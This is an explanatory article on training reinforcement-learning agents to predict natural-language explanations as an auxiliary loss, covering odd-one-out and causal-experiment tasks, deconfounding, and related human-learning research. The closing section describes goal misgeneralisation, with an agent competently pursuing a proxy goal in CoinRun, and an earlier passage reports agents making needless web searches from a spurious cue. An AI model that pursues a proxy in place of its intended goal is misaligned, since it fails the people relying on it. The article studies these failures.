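# Whether natural-language explanations can shape what reinforcement-learning agents attend to and learn

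## What does an explanation tell an agent that a reward does not?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room, and receives a numerical score called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Nobody has to demonstrate the right behaviour, but the reward doesn't indicate why a choice was right or wrong. Some researchers have therefore also trained agents on sentences that give those reasons or state which properties of a situation matter. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports the central experiments, which were done at DeepMind. Agents trained to output such sentences learned tasks, such as picking the odd one out of four objects, that agents trained with reward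 alone mostly failed to learn.

### How reward trains a network

Training runs as a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation, for instance the pixels of a camera image, and outputs an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward and the next observation. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

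G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) divides this network into two stages. An encoder turns the agent's observations into a vector of numbers, called the representation. Smaller networks, called heads, then use that vector as input. The policy head outputs a probability for each possible action, and the value head estimates the return the agent can expect from that point on. When a single image leaves out something important, such as an object behind the agent, the network also needs a memory so that the representation covers earlier observations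 too.

The network's weights start at random values, so the representation is of little use at first. A loss function measures how bad the outputs are. Its gradient gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the loss, and the training algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation runs backwards from the heads into the encoder, so an error in the policy's output also changes the representation. In a common family of methods, an update makes an action more probable when the return that followed it exceeded the value head's estimate, and less probable when it fell short. Over millions of steps, the encoder learns to preserve features that help earn reward, to the extent that the rewards reveal them.

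### What a score leaves open

Suppose a beginner learns to bake by bringing cakes to the office, where colleagues mark each one out of ten. One cake gets a nine. The baker did perhaps forty things while making it, from sifting the flour to humming along with the radio, and cannot tell from the mark which of them made the cake good. Working out which part of the behaviour earned the reward is called the problem of credit assignment.

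A reinforcement-learning algorithm works out which actions mattered by averaging over many cakes. After the mark of nine, it makes all forty actions somewhat more probable, including the humming. Humming precedes bad cakes as often as good ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over time. If sifting matters, its probability rises overall. This method works, but it takes many cakes, and it takes more when the chain of actions is longer or marks are rarer.

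The second weakness of reward is underspecification, which means that several rules fit the same rewards. Suppose the baker always uses a blue tin for a recipe with buttermilk and a grey tin for a recipe with plain milk, and the buttermilk cakes get the high marks. "Use buttermilk", "use the blue tin" and "use buttermilk in the blue tin" all fit every mark so far. More cakes of the same kind do not help, because every rule predicts each new mark equally well. The baker could swap the tins, since the rules then predict different marks. An agent can run such a test only if its environment allows it, and as long as its present rule earns full marks, the reward gives it no incentive to try. Which rule a network learns then depends on factors mostly unrelated to the task, such as which feature its encoder picks up more easily.

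If a colleague says the cake rose because the buttermilk reacted with the baking soda, the baker learns which of the forty steps mattered and that the ingredient, not the tin, made the difference. A score from zero to ten has only eleven possible values, and none of them identifies the step or the ingredient.

Lampinen and colleagues base their case for language on these same two weaknesses. They argue that explanations make credit assignment easier by linking a concrete situation to abstractions the learner can reuse, and that they let people learn from examples that would otherwise be ambiguous. They grant that agents could in principle learn most of the tasks in their study from reward alone, given enough data.

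### A second loss on the same representation

A network cannot take a colleague's remark to heart, so the remark has to enter through a loss. The usual device is an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective added to the one for reward:

L = L_RL + λ·L_aux

L_RL is the loss that comes from reward. L_aux is the loss on some further output, which an additional head computes from the same representation. The weight λ, which the researcher chooses, sets how much the second term counts. (With several auxiliary losses, Echchahed and Castro write a sum, with one weight for each.)

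Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each update pushes the encoder in the direction that helps to earn reward, plus λ times the direction that improves the additional output. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. If λ is very large, updates improve the additional output at the expense of reward. No general rule gives the right value, so researchers tune it. Echchahed and Castro point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that an auxiliary task benefits the main one. Lampinen and colleagues set λ so that the two kinds of loss had roughly the same magnitude early in training. That came to about 0.033 in most of their experiments and 0.2 in those where the agent had to learn to perform its own experiments.

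Almost anything can serve as the target. If the additional head has to redraw the input image, the loss is task-agnostic, since its target is the same whatever the task is, and the colour of the kitchen wall may count for as much as the contents of the jug. In explanation prediction the target is a sentence. The head assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss adds up, over the words w_1, w_2, … of the correct sentence, how improbable the head made each of them:

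L_aux = − Σ_j log p(w_j)

A correct word adds 0.69 to the loss if the head gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the head gave it 0.99. The head can reliably predict "buttermilk" only if the representation vector encodes what was in the jug, so lowering the loss forces that information into the vector. This loss does not specify an action, and its gradient does not change the policy head's weights. It affects the policy indirectly, by putting the relevant feature in usable form into the vector from which the policy head computes its choice. The reward still determines whether the policy comes to depend on that feature. The sentences are used only as training targets, so the finished agent can act without them.

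When rewards are rare, an auxiliary loss can also supply a gradient at steps where the reward is zero and the agent would otherwise learn little.

### What counts as an explanation

Lampinen and colleagues define an explanation as a string of language that indicates "a relationship between a situation, the agent's behavior, and abstract task structure". In their example, an agent that has just turned on an oven is told "turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking". This connects the agent's action to a goal through a cause that also applies to other ovens and other cakes. Their slides on the same work give the example of a program that fails to compile because the installed version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running code on graphics chips, is too old. A programmer who is told this can fix the failure and will know where to look next time.

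Their counterexample is "The oven is silver." This may well be true, but it doesn't describe what the agent did and has no bearing on baking. Relevance depends on the task, though. If the agent had to find the silver appliances in a showroom, the same sentence would give exactly the information that matters.

That dependence makes the boundary between explanation and description vague, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. No description can list every property of an object, so speakers tend to mention the ones that matter, and a well-chosen description highlights much the same features as an explanation would. Lampinen and colleagues therefore count task-relevant descriptions as explanations and use two kinds of sentence. Reward explanations come after a choice and state which features made it correct or incorrect, which fits the everyday sense of "explanation". Property explanations come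 before a choice and name the task-relevant properties of the object the agent is facing. These are a borderline case, because they give no reason and relate to the agent's behaviour only in that the agent has approached that object rather than another. Lampinen and colleagues also expect that predictions without any language could have the same effect if they highlighted the same abstract features. Their definition depends more on what a training signal is about than on its grammar or medium, so a benefit from "explanations" in this broad sense need not come from being given reasons.

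In AI, "explanation" also commonly means an account of a system's behaviour that researchers produce afterwards so that people can understand it, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan. That kind of explanation leaves the network's weights unchanged and is good if it is faithful and intelligible, whereas one used for teaching changes the agent's weights and is good if the agent learns better. The two can look alike, since an agent trained by explanation prediction outputs readable sentences about its choices. But the sentence and the action come from separate heads. The sentence can be correct while the policy relies on something else, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

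### The evidence from human learners

The idea of teaching agents this way came from psychology. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 24 eighth-grade students a text of 101 sentences on the human circulatory system. They asked 14 students to explain each sentence to themselves and the other ten to read the text twice. One student, on reading that a wall called the septum divides the heart, added that it keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing, which the sentences had not stated. From pretest to posttest, the explainers gained 32% and the re-readers 22%. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6% and 12.5%. The sample was small, and the explainers spent nearly twice as long on the text (2 hours 5 minutes on average, against 1 hour 6 minutes), so some of the advantage may come from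 study time. The benefit also doesn't extend to all kinds of learning. *No Causal Self‐Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 208 people studied invented facts and remembered them no better after self-explanation than after re-reading, either immediately or two weeks later.

If explaining helps with inference more than with recall, the reason may lie in what people accept as an explanation. Asked what caused a forest fire, people mention the unattended campfire but not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) propose that explanations pick out the causes that will be useful for predicting and intervening in future cases, a hypothesis they call "Explanation for Export". In one of their experiments, participants read short stories such as one about a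 genetic engineer who creates weed-eating gophers. He notices that the ones with pointy claws sell best and decides to create all his gophers that way, without knowing that such claws damage weed roots. Participants then judged whether his gophers have pointy claws *because* pointy claws damage roots. Of those who read a single story of this kind, 58% accepted such an explanation, compared with 81% of those who had first read two similar stories, which made the case look like part of a pattern. The experiment measured which explanations people find acceptable, not whether they learn more from them.

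*The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) tested learning with a task similar to the agent's. Participants studied eight cartoon robots of two types. Body shape, the more obvious feature, sorted six of the eight correctly, while a subtler rule, whether the feet were pointy or flat, sorted all eight. Of 75 people who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type, 26 found the foot rule, compared with 6 of 75 who had to describe the robots for the same length of time. The describers had mentioned feet more often, so attention to the right body part was not enough. Explainers described features in more abstract terms ("pointy" where a describer might write "triangle"), which may be how they found the rule. Explaining also led more people to the rule than thinking aloud (48 of 120 against 16 of 120) or free study (17 of 60 against 8 of 60). However,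 explainers were worse than describers at recognising the robots that fitted the obvious rule. Williams and Lombrozo predicted that explaining would do harm where no true pattern exists, and *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder) later showed that it can impair learning when a pattern has exceptions.

These human learners differ greatly from artificial agents. The students and the people who sorted robots made up their own explanations, and no one gave them the right answer. Lampinen's agents also had to produce explanations themselves, but training corrected each one against a true explanation. People also already know the language and can learn from a single explanation, whereas the agents started with no English and had to learn what the sentences meant while learning the task, through many repetitions of similar explanations.

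## Can agents learn tasks with explanations that they fail to learn from reward alone?

Agents can learn at least one family of puzzles with explanations that they fail to learn from reward alone. In a simulated 3D room, agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained to output explanations picked the right object 92.7% of the time. Agents trained without explanations did so 29.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The gap is partly due to the puzzle, which is easy to state but unusually hard to learn from reward alone.

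### Finding the odd one out

The agent stands in a room with four objects and has to pick the one that is unique. The objects vary in colour, texture, position and one further dimension, which is shape in a 2D version of the room and size in the 3D version. In each episode (one play of the task from start to finish) a single object is unique along a single dimension, and nothing tells the agent which dimension that is. Along the other dimensions, the values come in pairs. An episode in the 2D room might look like this:

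| Object | Colour | Texture | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | striped | triangle | corner |
| 2 | blue | striped | square | centre |
| 3 | red | checkered | triangle | centre |
| 4 | red | checkered | square | corner |

Object 2 is the answer, because it is the only blue one. At least two objects share every other property in the table.

An agent that has looked at objects 1, 2 and 3 but not object 4 cannot tell which is the odd one out. Object 1 is the only one in a corner, object 2 is the only blue one and the only square, and object 3 is the only checkered one. The agent needs to see object 4, which is also a checkered square in a corner. Leaving out object 2 instead causes the same problem. The other three are all red, but object 1 is the only striped one, object 3 the only one in the centre and object 4 the only square, so the agent would have three wrong candidates.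 Lampinen and colleagues note in their slides that no smaller set of the objects reveals the answer.

Learning about particular values does not help the agent in the next episode either. Blue may be correct in one episode, but the blue object may be one of a pair in the next, so an agent that always chooses blue objects earns no more than one that guesses. The 2D room has 19 colours, 11 shapes, 6 textures and 4 types of position, which makes 5,016 possible kinds of object. Only the relation of uniqueness stays constant across episodes, and a single reward carries very little information about it. A reward of 1 for choosing object 2 is as consistent with "blue", "striped", "square" or "whatever was nearest" as it is with "the only blue one".

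The 2D room is a grid of 9 by 9 tiles with a wall around it, and the agent receives it as an image of 99 by 99 pixels. The agent starts in the middle. At each step it can move one tile in any of eight directions or stay put, and it chooses an object by moving onto it. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The episode ends if the agent has chosen nothing after 128 steps.

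In the 3D room, the agent has a first-person view and ten possible actions, including looking around and grabbing an object in front of it. It has at most 450 steps. Its view is narrow, so it often cannot see all four objects at once and has to compare the one in front of it with others it saw earlier.

### From pixels to a sentence

At each time step, the agent's visual encoder first turns the image into a single vector. In 2D the encoder is a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image. Its first filters cover 9 by 9 pixels, the size of one tile of the room. In 3D the encoder is a deeper variant called a residual network.

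The vector then enters the memory, together with the reward from the previous step. The memory is a transformer, the type of network that underlies large language models. It keeps vectors from earlier steps and combines them with the current one, using weights that depend on the vectors' content. The colour of an object that the agent passed forty steps ago can therefore still influence its present choice. Ordinary transformers had proved hard to train as memories for reinforcement learning, so the agents use a design from *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which replaces the plain additions inside each layer with gates. A gate is a learned multiplier that controls how much of a layer's result passes on. The memory has four such layers and outputs the representation, a vector of 512 numbers from which all the heads compute their results.

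The policy head and the value head are small networks with one hidden layer each. They learn through V-trace, an algorithm that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*. Their system speeds up training by splitting the work. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play episodes in parallel and send the records to a learner, which updates the network. By the time a record arrives, the learner has usually changed the policy, so the record shows the behaviour of a slightly outdated one. V-trace corrects for this lag with a ratio:

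ρ_t = min( ρ̄, π(a_t | x_t) / μ(a_t | x_t) )

Here π(a_t | x_t) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a_t in situation x_t, μ(a_t | x_t) is the probability that the actor's older policy gave it, and ρ̄ is a cap that keeps rare actions from causing huge updates. The learner then changes the policy so as to make the action more probable, with a strength of

ρ_t · ( r_t + γ·v_{t+1} − V(x_t) )

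V(x_t) is the value head's estimate of the return, r_t is the reward, and v_{t+1} is V-trace's estimate of the return from the next step onwards, computed from the rewards that followed. A negative result makes the action less likely.

An agent that chooses among the four objects at random is right a quarter of the time, so a well-trained value head estimates 0.25 just before the choice. If the agent steps onto the correct object, it receives a reward of 1 and nothing more follows, so the bracket is 0.75. If the older policy gave this step a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.4, then ρ_t is 0.8 and the update has a strength of 0.6. After a wrong choice, the bracket is −0.25. On average, one guess in four raises the probability of the chosen action in proportion to 0.75, and the other three each lower it in proportion to 0.25. These changes cancel out unless the representation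 differs between correct and incorrect choices. The agent can learn to find the odd one out only if its representation encodes uniqueness, which it doesn't at the start of training.

Explanation prediction is meant to supply such features. The explanation head is an LSTM, a small recurrent network that outputs a sentence word by word from a 1,000-entry vocabulary. Before the agent chooses, the head is trained to output a property explanation whenever the agent is next to an object. The paper's appendix gives the example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the choice, the head is trained to output a reward explanation, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped" or "Incorrect because other objects are red horizontal-striped triangles or in-the-corner".

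In the episode from the table, an agent that walked onto object 2 would have to predict that the choice was correct because the object is uniquely blue. An agent that walked onto object 1 would have to predict that object 1 shares its color (red), texture (striped), shape (triangle) and position (in a corner) with other objects. A reward of 0 shows only that object 1 was wrong, while the explanation rules out each reason the agent might have had for choosing it.

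With 19 colours in the room, a head that has learned the sentence pattern but nothing about colour gives "red" a probability of 1 in 19. That word then adds about 2.9 to the explanation loss, or about 0.1 after the weight of 0.033. If all values are equally common, uniform guesses would add another 2.4 for shape, 1.8 for texture and 1.4 for position. Together the four words add 8.5, or 0.28 after weighting. The fixed words ("This is a") soon add almost nothing because they are the same every time, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the words for the object's properties.

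The agent never receives these sentences as input, and Lampinen and colleagues tested it without them. The simulator generated the sentences by filling in templates from its exact record of the room, so they were always true and complete, and their wording never varied. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could write such explanations, for example as comments on recorded episodes, but their experiments included none written by people. Human comments would contain mistakes and omissions, and would use different words for the same shade of red.

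### Success in the two rooms

At the end of training in the 2D room, agents with explanations chose correctly in 91.3% of episodes, compared with 61.9% for agents without them. In the 3D room, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%. These are averages over five training runs per condition in 2D and three in 3D, each started from different random weights. Three runs are few, but the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.2 percentage points in any condition, far smaller than the gaps of 29 points in 2D and 63 in 3D. Differences in the starting weights are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps.

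A poorly tuned baseline is a common reason for large performance gaps in machine learning, so Lampinen and colleagues searched for a good learning rate (the size of each update step) both with and without explanations. In 2D, a similar rate worked best for both. In 3D, they gave the agents without explanations a lower rate, which kept their success at chance level rather than below it. The two groups also had the same experience in the room. After a choice in 2D, the episode continued for up to 16 steps while the agent output the reward explanation, and agents that had no explanations to predict went through these steps too. Shortening this period to a single step in a follow-up test slowed learning only very slightly.

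The simulator gave correct object labels to only one group, so the comparison alone does not establish that explanations are better than any other additional signal. But simply adding another signal was not enough. All agents in the main 2D experiment also had to reconstruct the input image from the representation, and the baseline still stayed far below 90%.

The loss on the explanations fell steeply early in training, well before the agents had mastered the choice. This order fits the idea that learning the explanations helped the agents learn the policy.

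Both rooms contain the same puzzle, so success in 3D shows that the method works with a harder view and greater demands on memory, but it is little evidence about tasks with a different structure. Lampinen and colleagues expect the results to generalise because their variants cover several challenges. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) provide some support from outside the odd-one-out family in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. They report that predicting templated sentences about the agent's own state improved learning on most of 60 other gridworld tasks, with ten seeds per task.

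### What the baseline learned instead

Lampinen and colleagues broke the results down by dimension and found that the 61.9% success rate of agents without explanations reflected uneven learning. These agents learned quickly and solved the task fully when the odd one out had a unique position, learned it in part when the unique feature was colour, and made almost no progress on shape and texture. The agents with explanations learned all four dimensions.

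Suppose that each dimension is the relevant one in a quarter of the episodes. An agent that always found the object with the unique position or colour, and guessed in the remaining episodes, would score 62.5%. The baseline's average is very close to this, although its mix of successes was somewhat different because it had not fully mastered colour. An agent can therefore average in the sixties without a general concept of "the only one of its kind", just by learning to find an object that is unique in one or two dimensions.

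Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had found a similar ranking of features in image classifiers. For *What shapes feature representations?*, they generated 100,000 pictures of objects in ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They then fitted probes, small models that try to read a property from a frozen network's internal vectors. The probes could read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture, even in untrained networks with random weights. Next, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on labels that colour and shape predicted equally well. Colour became almost perfectly readable. Shape was much less readable, and in some layers of one network it was harder to read than before training. In some tests, an easy feature that predicted the label only weakly even suppressed a harder feature that predicted it better.

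The agents showed signs of the same suppression. Lampinen and colleagues trained some of them on a reduced task in which only shape or texture could be the relevant dimension. Without explanations, these agents learned the two hard features to some extent, whereas they had learned nothing about them in the full task, where the easy features could also be relevant. On another reduced task, where only position or colour could be relevant, agents learned just as fast without explanations as with them. Each of these conditions had only two seeds, so the exact speeds mean little, but the pattern suggests a plausible reason why explanations help. Reward reinforces whichever feature first helps the agent earn it. A property explanation always includes a word for each dimension, and the loss on the shape word does not shrink just because the agent has learned to earn reward from position. By the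 figures above, an uninformed guess produces a higher loss for colour, shape or texture than for position.

Easy features also mislead agents in quite different settings. In *Spurious Tool Use* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), language-model agents trained on task reward learned to associate an irrelevant prompt tag with web search. When the tag appeared on maths problems, their rate of needless searches rose by up to 39 percentage points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents trained on games that require relational reasoning systematically fail when the games become simpler, for example through a colour change that would hardly affect a human player.

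Might the baseline have got there in the end? With enough data it might have, as Lampinen and colleagues grant, especially in combination with other techniques, such as training on altered copies of the images. Their experiments therefore demonstrate a failure within a given budget of training. A recent theory of why networks prefer simple features gives an idea of what "enough data" depends on. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data:

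total cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe a model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. With few examples, L(p) dominates and the simplest model is preferred. A more complex and more accurate model is preferred once the bits it saves across all the examples exceed the extra bits needed to describe it, which happens when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If a rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where colour was the easy but unreliable feature and the shape of the digit was the harder but dependable one. As the amount of data grew, the networks moved from one feature to the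 next in the order the theory predicted.

In these terms, a rule based on unique positions is short and already earns reward in a quarter of the episodes or more. A rule that also covers texture is longer and needs more data before it becomes the better choice. Explanation prediction would make the longer rule easier to learn, because another loss has already built texture into the representation and the policy only needs to use it. This is an analogy, since Marty and colleagues studied classifiers with a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learner produces its own data, so an agent that relies on the easy feature may keep gathering experience that teaches it little about the hard one. It could then take far longer to switch than a classifier would, or never switch.

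### Learning to run experiments

In the tasks so far, the agent can find the answer by looking carefully. Lampinen and colleagues also built a version in which it has to carry out experiments. Each episode now has four trials, and in all four the agent earns a reward for picking an object that is unique along the same dimension (colour, shape or texture). The relevant dimension changes from one episode to the next, and the agent cannot directly observe which one it is.

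In the first three trials, no object is unique in any respect. The agent has three extra actions, which Lampinen and colleagues call a magic wand, for changing the colour, shape or texture of an object next to it. It can use the wand once per trial. If it makes an object unique in colour and gets a reward for picking it up, colour is the dimension that counts; otherwise it is shape or texture. In the fourth trial the wand no longer works. One object is now unique in colour, another in shape, another in texture, and the last in none of these, so the agent has to use what it learned in the first three trials.

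A correct choice earns 1 in each of the first three trials and 10 in the fourth. The best strategy is to test one dimension at a time and stay with the right one once it is found. An agent that finds it in the first trial earns 13 in total, and one that finds it in the second earns 12. After two failures, only one dimension remains, so the agent earns 1 in the third trial and 10 in the fourth, for a total of 11. An agent that recognises unique objects but has learned nothing from its experiments would be right in the fourth trial only one time in three.

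On the easy levels, all four objects look the same at the start, and the agent can transform one and pick it up. On the hard levels, the features come in pairs, for example two red objects and two blue ones. If the agent turns one red object blue, the other red object becomes unique, so the agent must pick up that untransformed object to test colour. Picking up the transformed object, which was right on the easy levels, is always wrong here.

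The explanations in this task also name the dimension that counts, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The agent has to predict this sentence using only what it has observed: which feature it changed, which object it took and whether a reward followed. If it could read the sentence in the first trial, it would not need to experiment. After one failed test, two dimensions are still possible, so the head can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on that word. After a second failure, or after a single success, the head can name the dimension with near certainty, and the loss falls towards zero. The loss thus trains the network to draw the inference it needs for the last trial, and does so at the time of the experiment, whereas the reward of 10 comes much later in an episode that can last 512 steps.

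With explanations, the agents reached 96.9% on the easy levels and 90.5% on the hard ones. Without explanations, they reached 24.0% and 24.6%, about what an agent would get in the final trial by picking one of the four objects at random. An agent that could only recognise that an object is unique would be expected to score higher, at one third. The agents' scores are averages over four seeds, with standard deviations of at most 1.6 points.

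The agents had some help besides the explanations. A short instruction in each trial specified whether to make an odd one out or find it. Training also included intermediate levels, on which some features matched and others came in pairs, to help the agents progress from the easy levels to the hard ones. The agents without explanations had the same levels and still learned nothing useful, so the explanations made the difference. The experiments are modest as science, though, because the hidden cause has only three possible values, the simulator guarantees that exactly one of them is right, and the wand offers exactly one action for testing each.

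Without explanations, agents in the wand task had to find out which of their many actions led to the large reward at the end, while also learning to see the objects in terms of the right features and relations. A later study, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), partly separates these two difficulties. It used the 2D wand environments, which are now public, but trained agents by imitation instead of reward. The researchers wrote an expert program that solves the task, recorded its play and trained the agents to assign high probability to the expert's actions. An imitator is given the right action at every step, so it does not have to work out which of its actions led to the reward.

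Like the earlier agents, the imitators predicted explanations as an auxiliary loss. They learned the task and could apply it to combinations of features held out of training. They could also do it when all three dimensions started out in pairs, although at most two had in training. Imitators that did not predict explanations learned and generalised less readily from the same expert. Better credit assignment therefore cannot account for the whole benefit of explanations. Like a reward, a recording of the expert walking to the third object does not show whether it went there for the colour, the shape or the texture.

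## When several features predict the reward equally well, can an explanation decide which one the agent uses?

In the tasks so far, an agent that went by colour alone lost reward whenever another dimension counted, so reward favoured the right rule, though agents without explanations rarely found it in the training they had. Lampinen and colleagues also built a version of the 2D room in which reward favours no single rule. The target differs from the other three objects in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent can earn full reward using any of the three. Agents that had to predict sentences about one of these dimensions came to rely on it. In a later test, where the dimensions pointed to different objects, they followed the explained one at least 86% of the time on average.

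### One target, three possible reasons

A training episode might contain one red striped triangle and three blue checkered squares. All four objects are in the same type of position, for instance against a wall, so position doesn't distinguish them. The next episode has new colours, shapes and textures, but one object again differs from the others in all three. Colour, shape and texture are therefore confounded. "Take the only one of its colour", "take the only one of its shape" and "take the only one of its texture" all lead to the same choice and earn the same reward, so more training of the same kind cannot separate these rules.

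The agents then faced a deconfounded test, in which the rules lead to different choices. A test room might look like this:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | square | checkered |
| 2 | red | square | checkered |
| 3 | blue | triangle | checkered |
| 4 | blue | square | striped |

An agent that chooses by colour takes object 2, one that chooses by shape takes object 3, and one that chooses by texture takes object 4. Object 1 has no unique feature. The training reward does not determine which dimension counts, so the room has no correct answer and the test only shows which dimension the agent uses.

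Lampinen and colleagues compared four groups of agents, with three training runs each. One group predicted no explanations. The other three predicted property and reward explanations as before, but only about one dimension. An agent in the shape group, for example, had to output that an object was a triangle and, after choosing the target, that it was correct because of its unique shape. Its explanations never mentioned colour or texture. All the explanations were true, and the reward was the same in every group.

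Without explanations, the agents most often chose the object with the unique colour (55.4% of test episodes), followed by the one with the unique shape (24.2%) and the one with the unique texture (15.4%). In the other 5%, they chose the plain object or nothing. An agent picking at random would choose the plain object a quarter of the time, so these agents had learned to look for an object with a unique feature.

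With explanations, the agents usually chose by the dimension the sentences described. The colour group chose the unique colour 95.5% of the time, the shape group chose the unique shape 87.5% of the time, and the texture group chose the unique texture 86.2% of the time. The explanations raised these rates by 40 percentage points for colour, 63 for shape and 71 for texture, so the effect was largest where the agents' preference without explanations was weakest.

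The results also varied less between training runs when explanations were given. Without explanations, the standard deviation was 7.6 points for shape and 6.7 for texture, so the random starting weights had a fair influence on the outcome. It was 2.9 with explanations about shape and 0.9 with explanations about texture. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Models that also received reasons for the labels agreed closely with one another on new data, while models given only labels came to agree only as the dataset grew.

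### Why predicting a word can separate what reward cannot

An explanation that mentions shape can lead the agent to use shape even when colour and shape always single out the same object and so predict the reward equally well. Lampinen and colleagues explain why in a footnote. The object is always unique in both features, but a given shape appears with different colours across episodes.

A smaller world, made up here for illustration, makes this easier to see. It has two colours and two shapes, and training consists of four kinds of episode:

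| Episode | Target | Other three objects |
|---|---|---|
| A | red triangle | blue squares |
| B | red square | blue triangles |
| C | blue triangle | red squares |
| D | blue square | red triangles |

In all four, the target is unique in both colour and shape, so both rules earn the same reward. Suppose the agent stands next to the target and has to predict the word for its shape. The red target is a triangle in episode A and a square in episode B. If the representation contains only colour, the explanation head can at best give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The loss approaches zero only if the representation encodes shape. Unlike uniqueness, which is a relation between objects and takes the same form in every episode, "triangle" is a property of one object and varies independently of "red".

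Without episodes B and C, every red object is a triangle and every blue object is a square. A head that receives only colour can then output "triangle" for red and "square" for blue without error, so the explanation loss no longer pushes the encoder towards shape. An agent that learns colour more easily than shape would probably rely on colour in the test, however often its training sentences mentioned triangles.

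Between these two extremes, the pressure to encode shape depends on how well colour predicts the shape word. The lowest average loss that a head can reach from colour alone is the conditional entropy:

H(shape | colour) = − Σ p(colour, shape) · log p(shape | colour)

The sum over all combinations of colour and shape is 0.69 when two equally common shapes are independent of colour. It falls to 0.33 if 90% of red objects are triangles and 90% of blue ones are squares, to 0.06 at 99%, and to zero at 100%. An explanation therefore has little influence over a feature whose values almost always go together with those of an easier one. Lampinen's 2D room is a favourable case because the simulator recombines its many colours, shapes and textures from one episode to the next.

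An agent can encode shape without acting on it, since the policy head could use colour while the explanation head used shape. The presence of shape information also cannot explain the result by itself, because the image-reconstruction loss requires some of it in every group. Timing may explain the result. The explanation loss fell early in the basic task, so shape may have been available before the policy had settled on a rule. That would also fit the remaining exceptions, since the policy is likely, but not certain, to adopt a feature that is available early.

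Naming the right feature does not always work, either. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, gave classifiers a choice between a feature that caused the label and one that only correlated with it, both equally easy to extract from the input. Retrieved explanations that named only the causal feature did not help, even when the correlation was reduced to zero. Explanations with full information about the task did help, and with 5,000 training examples the model learned to interpret them almost perfectly. These classifiers had to interpret a retrieved explanation and then apply it, whereas Lampinen's agents had to produce the explanation from the image, so the training acted directly on how they encoded the image.

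### The same effect without trial and error

Another possible reason for the effect is that the sentences change what the agent sees, since a reinforcement learner produces its own training data. An agent that has to predict shape words might move differently, for instance by visiting more objects before choosing, and so gather experience that makes shape easier to learn.

The 2023 imitation study makes this unlikely. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the deconfounding experiment with agents that only imitated the expert program. The target was again unique in all three dimensions, and the expert's actions did not depend on the explanations the learner had to predict. Even so, imitators that predicted explanations about shape tended to choose the unique shape in the test, and those that predicted explanations about another dimension tended to choose the object that was unique in that dimension.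 Lampinen and colleagues describe this generalisation as nearly perfect.

Explanations can therefore work without active trial and error. An imitator receives no reward during training and does not explore, so the difference between the groups must come from the additional loss. This makes the method relevant wherever people have recordings of good behaviour but cannot safely let an agent practise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that active learning can be much more efficient than passive learning, and that confounding remains a problem for any learner.

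### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the deconfounded test, an agent that goes by colour still crosses the room and picks an object that is unique in colour. If the designer had meant shape to count, the agent would be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the reward only in training.

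The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

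They also give a formal definition, which separates such cases from plain incompetence. Let τ be the agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. One can ask how probable τ would be if some goal had produced it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

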